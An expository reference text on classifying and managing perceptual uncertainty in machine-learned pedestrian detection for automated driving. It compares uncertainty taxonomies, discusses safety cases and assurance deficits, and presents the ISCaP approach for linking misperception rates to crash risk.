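# Classifying and Managing Perceptual Uncertainty in Machine-Learned Perception for Automated Driving

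## Perception, uncertainty and safety arguments in automated driving

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that drives a road vehicle for part or all of a trip. Engineers usually divide its work into three parts: perception establishes what is around the vehicle and how it is moving, planning decides what the vehicle should do, and control turns that decision into steering, braking and acceleration. Machine learning can play a role in all three and plays a key one in perception. Perception errors affect the later stages, since a planner cannot brake for a pedestrian who is missing from its input. In the workshop position paper *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2018) asked how engineers could state, measure and control the perceptual uncertainty of a machine-learned perception component.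 They used the term to mean limited knowledge of the true state of the world after sensing and interpretation.

### From sensor data to a list of objects

Many times a second, a perception component reduces camera images, radar returns or laser distance measurements to a list of objects. Each object has a class (pedestrian, cyclist, car), a position relative to the vehicle, and a motion, usually a speed and a direction. The planner works from this list and never receives the images.

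Nobody knows how to write by hand the rules that turn a grid of pixels into "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, standing still", so engineers use supervised learning, which fits a model to labeled examples. A team records sensor data on the road, and human labelers mark each object in the recordings, typically by drawing a box around it and choosing a class. A training program then runs the model (in practice a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers) on the recordings, compares its outputs with the labels, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the engineers test the model on labeled recordings that they kept out of training. If they are satisfied with the results, they freeze the model and install it in the vehicle. Czarnecki and Salay assume, as most safety researchers do for simplicity, that the model does not keep learning on the road.

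The labels serve as the ground truth, meaning the reference answer for training and testing, but they can be wrong. Labelers usually work from the same recordings as the model, so if glare hides a pedestrian in the image, that pedestrian may well be missing from the labels too, and the test will not count a miss. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) uses the term more strictly, for the complete and objective scene, and notes that engineers can model such a scene only in simulation. Here, the term keeps its machine-learning sense of the reference answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

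### The perception triangle

Czarnecki and Salay describe perception with a triangle, loosely inspired by the one semioticians use to relate words, ideas and things. Its corners are the real-world situation, the sensory data, and the concept the system is meant to recognize. Their example of a concept is the pedestrian, which they define as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. The concept also specifies which attributes matter for driving, such as the person's pose, extent, state of motion and activity.

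When a person stands still on a crosswalk, light from that person passes through the air, the windscreen and the lens to the camera chip, and a radar pulse bounces off them back to its antenna. This pathway, the sensory channel, is the first side of the triangle and produces an image and a radar return. Along the second side, the perception algorithm interprets those data and produces an instance of the concept, in this case a pedestrian standing still at a particular location. The third side links the concept directly to the world through the meaning of the word "pedestrian", which maps the concept to all the situations that contain one. Perception has to reverse that mapping, from a situation to the concept that fits it, and can do so only through the data.

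Czarnecki's lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, give a numerical example in which a person's true state is speed 0 and activity standing. The algorithm's set of credible states includes this one, but also speed 0.1 and activity walking. A probability distribution over the possible states can express this uncertainty, with each probability measuring how credible it is that a given state is the true one, given everything known about the perception setup. Some algorithms output such a distribution, but others output only a single best guess, and engineers then have to work out the uncertainty from other evidence, such as test results. The distinction between standing and walking can matter even at a speed of 0.1, because a planner could reasonably treat someone who has begun to cross quite differently from someone who is waiting.

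With supervised learning, the triangle appears twice, once for development and once for operation. In the development triangle, the model learns the concept of a pedestrian only from a finite set of labeled examples, which can cover only part of that concept. In the operation triangle, the frozen model is applied to new situations, perhaps through a camera that has shifted slightly out of alignment. Czarnecki and Salay attach seven sources of uncertainty to points on these two triangles, including vague concept definitions and unfamiliar roads.

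### Perception as measurement

The accuracy of a perception component, meaning the closeness of its estimate to the true state, cannot be measured on the road because the true state is unknown there. Metrologists met this problem long ago, and Czarnecki and Salay borrow their solution from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which treats accuracy as a qualitative idea and estimates uncertainty instead. ISO's *GUM Introduction* gives the example of two people who measure the same product with the same ruler on different days. They will probably get different results, because the room has warmed up or one of them has better eyesight.

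The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008) defines measurement uncertainty as a parameter that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measured quantity. Error is the difference between the result and the true value, which nobody can know exactly. A result can happen to be very close to the true value even when its uncertainty is large. Similarly, a detector can report a pedestrian's position correctly in a badly lit image without giving anyone grounds to rely on it in the next one.

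Since the error cannot be known, the engineer lists everything that could have spread or shifted the result and evaluates each item. JCGM lists ten possible sources of uncertainty, several of which apply almost directly to perception: an incomplete definition of the thing measured, a sample that does not represent it, poorly understood effects of the environment, limited instrument resolution, and personal bias in reading the instrument, which in perception means bias among labelers. JCGM illustrates the problem of definition with a one-metre steel bar. Someone who wants its length to the nearest micrometre has to specify the temperature and pressure, which is unnecessary if the nearest millimetre is enough. How carefully a "pedestrian" needs defining likewise depends on what the vehicle will do with the result.

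Some uncertainty remains even after a known error is corrected. If engineers find that a camera places every pedestrian half a metre too far away, they can subtract half a metre, but they can't be certain that half a metre is the right amount. An effect that nobody has recognized adds to the error but cannot be included in the uncertainty estimate. This is a strong reason to search for such effects systematically and not to believe that any list of them is complete.

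JCGM distinguishes two ways of evaluating a source of uncertainty. Type A evaluation uses statistics from repeated observations, and Type B uses any other sound knowledge. A miss rate counted on a test set would be Type A, while an experienced engineer's judgment of how well that test set represents a particular city's streets would be Type B. JCGM accepts both and expresses both as probability distributions.

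Test-set accuracy is one of several inputs to a safety argument. In a sample requirement from Czarnecki's slides, the system must detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 m, with a delay of at most 0.5 s, a probability of missed detection of 10⁻⁹ or less, and a position accurate to ±0.5 m, all within its stated operating conditions. (Czarnecki leaves open whether the probability applies to each image or to each encounter.) If a test of n independent encounters produces no misses, the usual 95 percent upper bound on the miss probability is about 3/n, so a bound of 10⁻⁹ would take roughly three billion encounters without a miss. Even that bound holds only if the labels were right and the tested encounters resembled those on the road, and a test score cannot establish either condition.

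The borrowing has limits. For a physical measurement, the GUM supplies arithmetic for combining the sources. When the inputs vary independently, the rule is, to a first approximation,

u(y)² = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² · u(xᵢ)²

Here f is the formula that yields the result y from inputs xᵢ, each u is a standard deviation, and the derivative measures how strongly the result responds to each input. The rule requires a known f, but Czarnecki and Salay offer none for how labeling mistakes, gaps in the data and a dirty lens combine to cause a missed pedestrian, and they leave the systematic analysis of those effects to later work. The 2008 text also deals mainly with well-defined physical quantities, whereas "pedestrian" is a category. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a newer introduction to the series, is broader and covers computational processes and properties of objects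 or events. It still calls for comparison with a measurement standard at some point, and a pedestrian detector's closest equivalent is its labels. So perception engineers can today adopt mainly the practice of naming the sources of uncertainty, evaluating each one and stating how they did so.

### Operating conditions, and hazards without a fault

A detector's uncertainty cannot be estimated for every road, so the task is limited to the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function. ISO takes the concept from an SAE International vocabulary, whose current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The conditions can include road types, geographic area, weather, traffic, time of day and properties of the vehicle itself, such as its speed. ODDs range from narrow, as for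 a shuttle on a fenced-off campus, to unlimited, as for a hypothetical robotaxi that could go anywhere. Safety requirements depend on the ODD because the hazard analysis examines the situations it allows and derives from them which facts the system must perceive, and with how much uncertainty.

An automated vehicle can fail to detect a pedestrian even when nothing has broken. ISO 26262, the older standard for automotive electronics, covers faults in hardware and software, while ISO 21448 covers the hazards that remain when every part works as built. ISO attributes these hazards to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a system's specification or limits on its performance, and which lead to hazardous behavior when a triggering condition occurs in the environment. For example, some circumstance on a highway might cause an emergency braking system to mistake a road sign for a vehicle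 ahead and brake hard.

ISO defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings and a scenario as a sequence of scenes in which things happen. When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency inside a single component, ISO calls the result an output insufficiency. For perception components, this reference instead uses "misperception", meaning an output that differs from the correct answer for that input.

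### Safety cases and assurance deficits

A safety case is the document that supports the decision on whether a vehicle may drive. It presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument starts from a broad claim ("the vehicle is acceptably safe in this ODD") and breaks it into narrower ones until each can be supported by something an engineer can produce, such as a test report.

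The evidence for a safety claim is never perfect. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues list some of the ways software tests can fail to support the claim they are cited for. The test cases may not capture the requirement, the coverage may have holes, the testers may have run the wrong version, or the oracle (whatever decides which output counts as correct) may be faulty. For a learned detector, the oracle is the ground truth. Hawkins and colleagues call any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence an assurance deficit. If nobody has tested a detector on people under umbrellas, for example, there is an assurance deficit, and the missing test might support the safety claim or refute it.

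Czarnecki and Salay draw a related distinction between the objectives of reducing the risk of a crash and reducing uncertainty about whether the system will behave acceptably. A detector could be excellent without good evidence that it is, and a mediocre one could be very well understood.

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues suggest mitigating an assurance deficit by changing the design, limiting the conditions of use, adding an independent line of support to the argument, or gathering more evidence. They accept that some deficits will remain, because a team could go on collecting evidence forever. Whether a remaining deficit is tolerable depends on how likely it is to hide counter-evidence and how much that counter-evidence would weaken the argument. The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* also lists openly accepting the risk as an option, and adds that operators may relax a restriction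 as experience in service fills the gap. None of these methods works if the team looks only for supporting evidence. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, counts confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with assurance after the fact and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. He proposes that teams actively look for ways the system may be unsafe.

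### A running example and a form for recording gaps

The following sections use the example of a camera-based pedestrian detector for daytime city driving at up to 40 km/h. For each image, it outputs a list of pedestrians with their positions and motion, and the planner brakes or steers based on this list. At 40 km/h, the car travels about 5.6 m during the half-second delay in Czarnecki's sample requirement, before braking begins. This description of the detector is loose, as first project briefs tend to be. For example, "daytime" leaves rain, tunnels and low winter sun unspecified, and part of the work is to find out which of these omissions matter.

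The other recurring element is the gap entry, a form with seven fields for recording one assurance deficit. Both the example and the form were created for this reference, so the example represents no manufacturer's product and no standard prescribes the form. The form does build on the literature on assurance deficits. Its fields for mitigation, remainder and restriction follow Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, and its last field extends the York idea that a decision about a gap can change as knowledge grows. The entry below is invented to show the form in use.

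| Field | What it records | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the uncertainty comes from | Parked vans hide part of a pedestrian's body |
| Claim affected | The statement in the safety case that the gap weakens | The detector reports pedestrians early enough for the car to stop from 40 km/h |
| Mitigation | What the team did to reduce the gap | More training images of partly hidden people |
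| Measurement | How the team checked the effect | Miss rate on test images, sorted by how much of the body is hidden |
| Remainder | What is still unknown or unsolved | People who are almost wholly hidden until they step out |
| Restriction on use | The limit on operation that the remainder calls for | Lower speed beside rows of parked vehicles |
| What would reopen it | The event or finding that sends the team back to the entry | A miss on the road at a level of hiding that the tests had passed, or a new camera position |

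In this entry, most of the risk reduction comes from the speed restriction. More training images can help the system detect a person whose head and shoulders show above a bonnet, but not a person completely hidden by the van. Driving more slowly gives the car time to stop after that person appears.

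## Choosing a classification of uncertainty sources

The first field of a gap entry names the source of the uncertainty. A team needs an agreed list of sources, because if engineers each use their own words, nobody can later find all the entries about labels or check whether anyone has looked at the sensors. Researchers have proposed several lists for different purposes, and a team that picks one without knowing its purpose may find that some of the team's problems fit none of the categories.

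One case shows how the lists differ. Suppose the car in the running example approaches a row of parked vans shortly after sunset. A person is pushing a bicycle across the road, and a van hides the person's legs and the front wheel. The detector reports no pedestrian. An engineer could blame the fading light, the van, the camera, a shortage of such scenes in the training data, labelers who marked people with bicycles as cyclists, the trained network, or the decision to use a daytime detector at dusk. Several of these causes could apply at once.

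### Seven sources and how they affect one another

Czarnecki and Salay made their list of seven uncertainty sources for people who have to supply evidence about a perception component. The table applies each source to the person with the bicycle.

| Source | What is uncertain | In this case | Other sources it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Concept | Whether everyone reads the definition in the same way | Someone walking beside a bicycle is not a rider and so counts as a pedestrian, but does the bicycle count as part of their extent? | F2, F5 |
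| F2 Development coverage | Whether the training and test situations cover the concept and the ODD | The recordings contain few people pushing bicycles, and almost none in poor light | F6 |
| F3 Scene | How much of the relevant state the scene lets anyone observe | The van and the dusk hide part of the person | F5 |
| F4 Sensor | How much of the available information the sensor captures | The camera image is noisy in low light | F5 |
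| F5 Labeling | Whether the labels are right | Some labelers chose "cyclist" | F6, by implication |
| F6 Model | What the model has learned and how it will decide | The network may treat any bicycle as a sign of a rider | None stated |
| F7 Operational domain | Whether the situations and sensors in operation match those of development | The team recorded only in full daylight, or the camera has since slipped | None stated |

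The last column matters when deciding what to fix first. If the written definition does not mention people who push bicycles, labelers will disagree about them (F5), and the engineers who select recordings will not know whether to look for them (F2). Both defects affect the training data and lead to strange model behavior (F6). Retraining the network addresses only the last of these problems. Relabeling the images before fixing the definition would not help much either, since the new labelers would face the same ambiguity.

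Czarnecki and Salay say explicitly that difficult scenes and limited sensors affect labels. They only imply that labeling uncertainty (F5) affects model uncertainty (F6), by saying that model uncertainty depends on the training data. Dusk can therefore cause problems both in training, when a labeler overlooks a person in a dark image, and on the road, when the vehicle encounters a person in similar light. These links are another obstacle to using the GUM's arithmetic, which assumes independent inputs.

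The original paper's passage on F2 describes perceptual uncertainty as decreasing when the data lack relevant situations or contain too few of them. This appears to be a slip, because the argument makes sense only if uncertainty increases.

The seven sources also differ in when a team can assess them. Czarnecki and Salay want engineers to assess the scene, the sensor, the model and the operational domain (F3, F4, F6 and F7) during both development and operation. The definition, the development data and the labels are fixed before operation begins.

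### Uncertainty about a single output

A test score is an average over many images. A planner's braking decision must account for the reliability of the model's output for the current image, which may be much lower than average at dusk. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes Kläs and Vollmer's earlier classification, which separates the uncertainty in a model's output into three layers, like those of an onion.

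The innermost layer is model fit, the error caused by the learned model's limitations. Engineers estimate it from test data. Data quality adds uncertainty when the input is poor, for example because of low resolution, bad light or a lens out of focus. This added uncertainty is the difference between the uncertainty that testers observe in a given situation and the part that model fit explains.

The outermost layer, scope compliance, concerns how likely it is that the vehicle is using the model in the setting engineers intended. Kläs treats this setting as a statistical population with limits in time, space and subject matter, such as all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. A model tested on that population is out of scope on an American road. It can also fall out of scope in Germany, which introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017. Kläs considers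 this kind of change, called concept drift, unavoidable in the long run for most such models.

For the person with the bicycle, the poor light is a data-quality problem. The van that blocks the view probably is too, although Kläs does not mention such obstructions. Dusk may also be a scope-compliance problem if engineers validated the detector only in full daylight. If the detector mistakes people with bicycles for cyclists even in a clear picture, it has a model-fit problem. The classification has no separate layer for the vague definition or the wrong labels, and wrong labels can even make model fit look better than it is.

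These omissions are less serious if the aim is to estimate uncertainty on board the vehicle, which cannot observe how its training images were labeled. Kläs points out that such an estimate may need information that is useless for recognition. For example, an image's low resolution is a good reason to trust the output less, but knowing the resolution does not help to find a pedestrian, and training will often discard that information. One remedy is to model the output and its uncertainty separately.

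DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a German specification on uncertainty quantification, includes an example of this kind for traffic-sign recognition. It uses an "uncertainty wrapper", a component around the model that draws on external sources of information. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) also describes wrappers as a way to estimate uncertainty during operation, but warns that the estimates are often so high that the system would take remedial action too frequently.

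### What the developers know, and what they can do about it

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020) starts from what developers know. An organization that builds a vehicle relies on models of the vehicle and the road. The paper uses "model" to mean any representation from which people draw conclusions, including equations, diagrams, fault analyses and the ideas in a developer's head. Uncertainty arises where such a model is inexact or incomplete.

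A universe with two planets can illustrate three types of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains in a chosen probabilistic model. Someone who has recorded where the planets tend to be can state the probability of finding one in a given region, but not where it is now. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a gap that the developers know about. For example, the planets may be lumpy while the equations treat them as points, or the probabilities may rest on only a few observations. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility of a third planet that nobody has thought of. More observations make the estimates for the two known planets more precise, but accounting for a third planet requires a new model.

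A team might treat a person pushing a bicycle out from behind a van as a random event with a certain frequency, which makes the uncertainty aleatory. Uncertainty about how often the detector misses such people is epistemic if the team knows it has too few test images to estimate the rate. If nobody on the team has thought of people pushing bicycles, the uncertainty is ontological. It becomes epistemic once someone notices one in a recording, even though the hazard on the road has not changed.

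Gansch and Adee then turn to countermeasures. They adapt four means from a well-known taxonomy of dependability by the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues, who had applied them to faults:

- Prevention avoids the uncertainty, for instance through a simpler architecture or a narrower ODD. The car does not drive itself after sunset.
- Removal reduces the uncertainty during development or after release. The team analyzes and tests scenes with people pushing bicycles, and watches the fleet's recordings for road users it had not considered.
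- Tolerance lets the vehicle cope with uncertainty that remains. A second sensor with different weaknesses covers the same area, or the detector flags its own doubtful outputs.
- Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty is present and how much will turn up later. Managers need this estimate when they decide whether to release the vehicle.

As a rule of thumb, prevention comes first because it makes further measures unnecessary. Gansch and Adee do not expect prevention and removal to be enough on an open road, so the vehicle also needs some tolerance. However, tolerance helps little against ontological uncertainty, because engineers can build in only what they know. Two overlapping cameras, for example, won't add a category of road user that nobody has defined. Field observation, a form of removal, is better suited to this problem.

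Some measures are hard to classify as either prevention or tolerance. Driving more slowly beside parked vans, as in the earlier gap entry, seems closer to tolerance because the person stays just as hidden. Keeping the car off such streets would be prevention.

Gansch and Adee also extend the fault tree, a standard method of safety analysis. Engineers put an undesired event, such as a collision, at the top of the tree and work down through AND and OR gates to causes they cannot break down further. In a basic fault tree these gates are deterministic, so a given combination of causes either produces the event or does not. Dusk fits this scheme poorly because it makes a miss more likely but not certain.

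Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. A table at each node gives the probability of each outcome for every combination of causes. Their small example has one node for the actual object and one for the result of perception. For illustration, they assume that 60 percent of objects are cars, 30 percent are pedestrians and 10 percent are something the developers did not foresee. For 2,000 objects, their probabilities give the following average numbers of results.

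| Actual object | Number of objects | Result "car" | Result "pedestrian" | "Car/pedestrian" | Result "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,200 | 1,080 | 6 | 60 | 54 |
| Pedestrian | 600 | 3 | 540 | 30 | 27 |
| Unknown | 200 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 140 |

The "car/pedestrian" column holds the cases that the developers cannot yet assign to either class because they do not know the classifier's performance well enough. The classifier itself never outputs this label. Under evidence theory, the mathematical framework behind the method, the chance that the classifier recognizes a pedestrian correctly therefore lies between 90 and 95 percent (540 to 570 of the 600), and more testing should narrow this range. In the network, the 60/30/10 split is aleatory uncertainty, the "car/pedestrian" column is epistemic, and the row for unknown objects is ontological.

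The last column shows why that row is worth including. Unknown objects make up a tenth of all encounters but account for 140 of the 221 cases in which perception reports nothing. An analysis limited to cars and pedestrians would leave those 140 out. The row's results add up to 180 instead of 200 because Gansch and Adee's probabilities for unknown objects sum to 0.9, apparently by mistake. Depending on where the missing 20 belong, unknown objects' share of the cases with no report is between 63 and 66 percent.

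The drawback is that the number of probabilities someone has to supply grows exponentially with the number of causes. A node with five causes, each with three states, needs a table with 243 rows, and a safety reviewer can ask for any row to be justified.

### Weak points in a safety argument

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, examined why it is so difficult to argue convincingly that a learned function is safe. They write the claim to be defended as a contract, which in simplified notation reads

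for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the system, M for the trained model, and G for what the model's output must guarantee, such as locating objects to within 20 cm. No realistic model will keep this contract for every input. The practical requirement is therefore that the guarantee holds with sufficient probability for inputs that meet the assumptions:

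P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion. Engineers cannot calculate the left-hand side, because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input will occur on the road. They can only estimate the failure rate from samples. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate the assurance gap, and trace it to three dimensions of uncertainty: the input space and task, the data, and the machine-learning model.

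Whether people pushing bicycles at dusk belong to the input space, and what the detector should report for them, are questions about the input space and task. A shortage of such people in the datasets and wrong labels are both data problems. If the network handles one such scene correctly and fails on another that looks almost the same, the problem lies with the model. Burton and Herd also use a pedestrian detector as an example, and list an incomplete understanding of what constitutes a pedestrian among the weaknesses in the definition of its input space. One of their suggestions is to simplify the requirement so that the system must detect every obstacle, human or not, which would make it unnecessary to decide whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian.

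Burton and Herd's classification suits a reviewer because each dimension corresponds to claims that the safety case must contain. They also grade how much confidence the support for a claim deserves.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) use the same scheme in *What's Really Different with AI?*, but they separate the concerns specific to AI-based systems from those that are not. They argue that any system operating on an open road needs a careful definition of its input space, even if engineers wrote every rule by hand. Class labels, class distributions and dataset coverage are specific to AI-based systems. If they are right, a team should not leave the question of how to handle dusk in the input space definition to its machine-learning specialists, because the people responsible for the whole vehicle would have to answer it anyway.

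### Comparing the four classifications

None of these researchers maps their categories onto all of the others, so the correspondences below are a matter of judgment.

| Czarnecki and Salay | Kläs | Gansch and Adee | Burton and Herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Concept | No place | Epistemic if the team knows that the definition is vague, ontological if a kind of road user never occurred to it | Input space and task |
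| F2 Development coverage | Scope compliance for unrepresentative test data, model fit for too little training data | Epistemic for known gaps, ontological for unknown ones | Data |
| F3 Scene | Data quality | Aleatory for a given model, epistemic where nobody has measured the effect | Input space and task |
| F4 Sensor | Data quality | Aleatory for noise, epistemic for doubtful calibration | Data, and assumptions about the system |
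| F5 Labeling | No place | Mostly epistemic | Data |
| F6 Model | Model fit | Mostly epistemic | Machine-learning model |
| F7 Operational domain | Scope compliance | Epistemic for expected changes, ontological for unforeseen ones | Input space and task |

Kläs, Burton and Herd, and Czarnecki and Salay all have a separate category for the trained model. They classify the van differently, as part of the scene, as poor data quality or as part of the input space, but a team would run much the same tests in each case. Their differences over the definition and the labels matter more, because a team that used only Kläs's layers could fill in every category without checking whether its labelers agreed on what a pedestrian is.

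Entries repeat in the column for Gansch and Adee because each of their types can apply to several sources. Almost any source can be poorly measured, and several can involve something that nobody has thought of. Their classification therefore works better alongside a list of sources than in place of one.

The words "data" and "model" are likely to cause confusion when teams combine the classifications. In Kläs's "data quality", the data are the inputs the vehicle applies the model to, whereas Burton and Herd use "data" for the training and test datasets. "Model" usually means the trained network, but Gansch and Adee use it for the developers' representation of the vehicle and its surroundings.

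The term "aleatory" also needs some caution, because engineers often take it to mean that nothing can be done about the uncertainty. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty (the same term with a different ending) as Var(Y|x), the variance that remains in the answer Y when the input x is known, and count everything else as epistemic. What counts as aleatoric therefore depends on what x contains. The roll of a fair die is random if nobody measures the throw, but predictable, at least in principle, if someone measures its starting position and every rotation. Similarly, a single camera cannot see the legs behind the van, but another camera mounted higher up might. Gansch and Adee likewise call aleatory uncertainty irreducible only for a given choice of model.

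Gruber and colleagues also reject the idea that a sufficiently flexible network makes model uncertainty negligible. That idea assumes that all relevant features are available and measured without error, which is false when a person is half hidden by a van.

Czarnecki and Salay's list seems the best of the four for daily work on a perception component, because each entry points to something a particular person can inspect, such as a written definition, a set of labels or a camera. Kläs's layers suit engineers who decide what the vehicle should monitor while driving. Gansch and Adee's types and means help with choosing countermeasures and deciding on release, and Burton and Herd's dimensions help with reviewing the safety case.

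A gap entry can combine these classifications. The source field takes a label from F1 to F7, and the mitigation field can record whether a measure prevents, removes or tolerates the uncertainty. The remainder field can record known gaps separately from an allowance for unknown ones.

### How well the seven sources hold up

Czarnecki and Salay present their list in a short position paper without a case study. They name ways to assess each source, such as statistics on disagreement between labelers, but leave three larger tasks as next steps: a systematic analysis of how to measure the sources and their effects, methods to control those effects, and the arguments and evidence for a safety case. *The missing link* (2021), by Salay, Czarnecki and co-authors, addresses part of the third task with a template that connects claims about the whole system to claims about the perception component. The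 paper leaves a more systematic treatment of confidence to future work.

More recent research has not settled on a standard list. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena et al., 2026) surveyed 186 studies of systems that combine computers with physical processes, from robots to power grids. It found many overlapping terms that research communities use differently, and no consolidated taxonomy connecting them. The most common category was uncertainty about safety and specifications, ahead of uncertainty about the environment and about models. This gives some support for including an entry like F1, which Kläs's layers lack, although the survey's category is much broader than the definition of a single concept.

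*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) offers a more detailed taxonomy, which describes uncertainty along 12 dimensions, including life-cycle stage, duration and how an uncertainty propagates between components. The researchers developed it from a survey of practitioners who work with four robots and from language-model outputs that practitioners reviewed. Propagation would be a useful addition to a gap entry because of the dependencies among F1 to F7. Twelve fields per uncertainty would probably be too many for most teams to keep up to date.

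*The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) covers causes similar to F3 and F4 but does not cite Czarnecki and Salay. It sorts the physical causes of perception failures into the perceiving vehicle, the environment and the target, and then models how they combine. Glare, for example, arises when sunlight from the environment shines into the vehicle's camera and hides the target. An engineer using the seven sources would have to decide whether to file glare under the scene or the sensor, although it belongs under both. Czarnecki and Salay do say that sensor properties act in combination with the scene, so it makes sense to test the two together and cross-reference the entries. Williams's framework has no branch for definitions or labels, and his paper presents sample diagrams but no experimental results.

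The seven sources also leave out problems with the development tools and the hardware. Burton and Herd include a claim about these because a network can behave differently on the vehicle's computer than it did in the laboratory. The computer may calculate with lower numerical precision, or engineers may have pruned the network to make it fit. F7 covers differences between the sensors used in development and operation, but not between the computers, so a team has to add this problem to F6 or give it a separate entry. The list also doesn't cover mistakes in the safety requirements. A detector might meet a required range of 10 m with very little uncertainty, and the car could still hit someone if 10 m was too short.

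F2 and F7 overlap. F2 concerns the situations development should have covered, while F7 concerns whether development adequately reflected the situations the vehicle meets. Both apply if the car encounters a person pushing a bicycle at dusk and the training data contain nobody like that. Kläs similarly discusses both unrepresentative test data and use outside the intended scope under the heading of scope compliance.

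A workable convention is to compare the situation with the written ODD and concept. If they cover the situation but the data do not, the gap belongs to F2, even if the team discovers it only after release. If they do not cover it, or if the world or the sensors have changed since development, the gap belongs to F7. In the running example, the choice between F2 and F7 for the person with the bicycle depends on whether "daytime" includes the half hour after sunset, which the brief does not specify.

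The list also assumes supervised learning and a model that stays frozen in operation. Nolte and colleagues treat unsupervised learning during operation as an additional category of challenges. They note that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, allows for other requirements where a system retrains itself online. For such a vehicle, the evidence on development coverage and on the model (F2 and F6) would start to go out of date as soon as the car left the factory. A manufacturer that retrains its detector in the laboratory and releases a new version every few months still meets the assumption, but has to reopen the affected gap entries for each version.

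## Deriving the perception errors a vehicle can tolerate

A team can use the seven sources to identify where a perception error can come from, but not to judge whether it matters. Even a good detector makes far more errors than anyone could investigate. To decide which ones to work on, engineers have to start from the crashes they want to prevent and work back to the errors that could cause them.

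### Why an average score is not enough

Engineers usually summarize a detector's performance on a whole test set in a single number, such as recall, the share of real objects that the detector found. Recall counts a parked car missed at 80 m the same as a stopped car missed at 15 m in the vehicle's own lane, although only the second miss is likely to cause a crash. Czarnecki and Salay similarly distinguish missing a big pothole, which is a safety problem, from missing minor roughness, which makes the ride somewhat less comfortable.

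As the dusk example showed, an average also hides where a detector does badly. Suppose a detector misses 2 percent of pedestrians in ordinary weather and 20 percent in heavy rain, and that heavy rain falls 5 percent of the time. The overall miss rate is 2.9 percent, close to the figure for ordinary weather. For this reason, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to statistical safety arguments that assume one failure probability for all conditions.

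Safety cases have often left out the step that connects such scores to crashes. *The missing link* illustrates the omission with two sample claims from an earlier safety-case template by Bloomfield and colleagues. One is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the other is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

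### From crashes to missed frames

Salay, Czarnecki and co-authors propose a template to supply that step, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It starts from the probability that a crash caused by a misperception occurs in a randomly chosen frame of driving, and ends with error rates a tester can measure. A frame is one sensor reading together with the detector's output for it. The argument covers a single perception component and assumes that everything else in the vehicle works as designed.

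Nobody could measure that probability directly, so the first step divides the crashes among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it. In one of them, the car is waiting to turn left, and the detector misses or misplaces an oncoming vehicle for so many frames that the planner believes the way is clear. If the patterns do not overlap, their bounds add up:

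P(crash caused by misperception) ≤ B₁ + B₂ + … + R

Each B is the bound for one pattern, and R covers the crashes that fit none of them. Where two patterns overlap, engineers can define a third for the overlap. The limit applies to the total, so a team can accept more risk in one pattern if it achieves less in another. For R, the researchers suggest starting from a US government list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6 percent uncovered. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers' crashes also apply to automated vehicles. That is a large assumption, because a detector might miss a van just because it has an odd shape, which an attentive person would not do.

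The second step splits the bound for each pattern into three factors:

B = P(crash | scenario, errors) · P(errors | scenario) · P(scenario)

The first factor, the crash rate, is the share of dangerous sequences that end in a crash. Engineers can estimate it by injecting errors into simulated drives, or set it to 1, which only makes the bound more cautious. The second, the misperception rate, is how often the component produces one of these sequences when the scenario occurs. The third, the exposure, is how often the scenario occurs, and it should come from the hazard analysis for the whole vehicle. Engineers also have to show that the pattern is complete, meaning that no misperception outside it could cause a crash in the same scenario.

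The misperception rate depends heavily on circumstances such as rain, lighting or the colour of the other car. ISCaP calls these perception-only conditions because they affect how well the component perceives without constraining how the vehicle drives. The third step averages over them:

P(errors | scenario) = Σⱼ P(errors | scenario, conditionⱼ) · P(conditionⱼ | scenario)

The nominal condition covers every case that the other conditions don't. Weather services and vehicle sales statistics can supply some of the conditions' frequencies, but a condition's frequency may depend on the scenario. For example, rain is more common in scenarios with a slippery road. Identifying the conditions that matter is part of scene and sensor testing.

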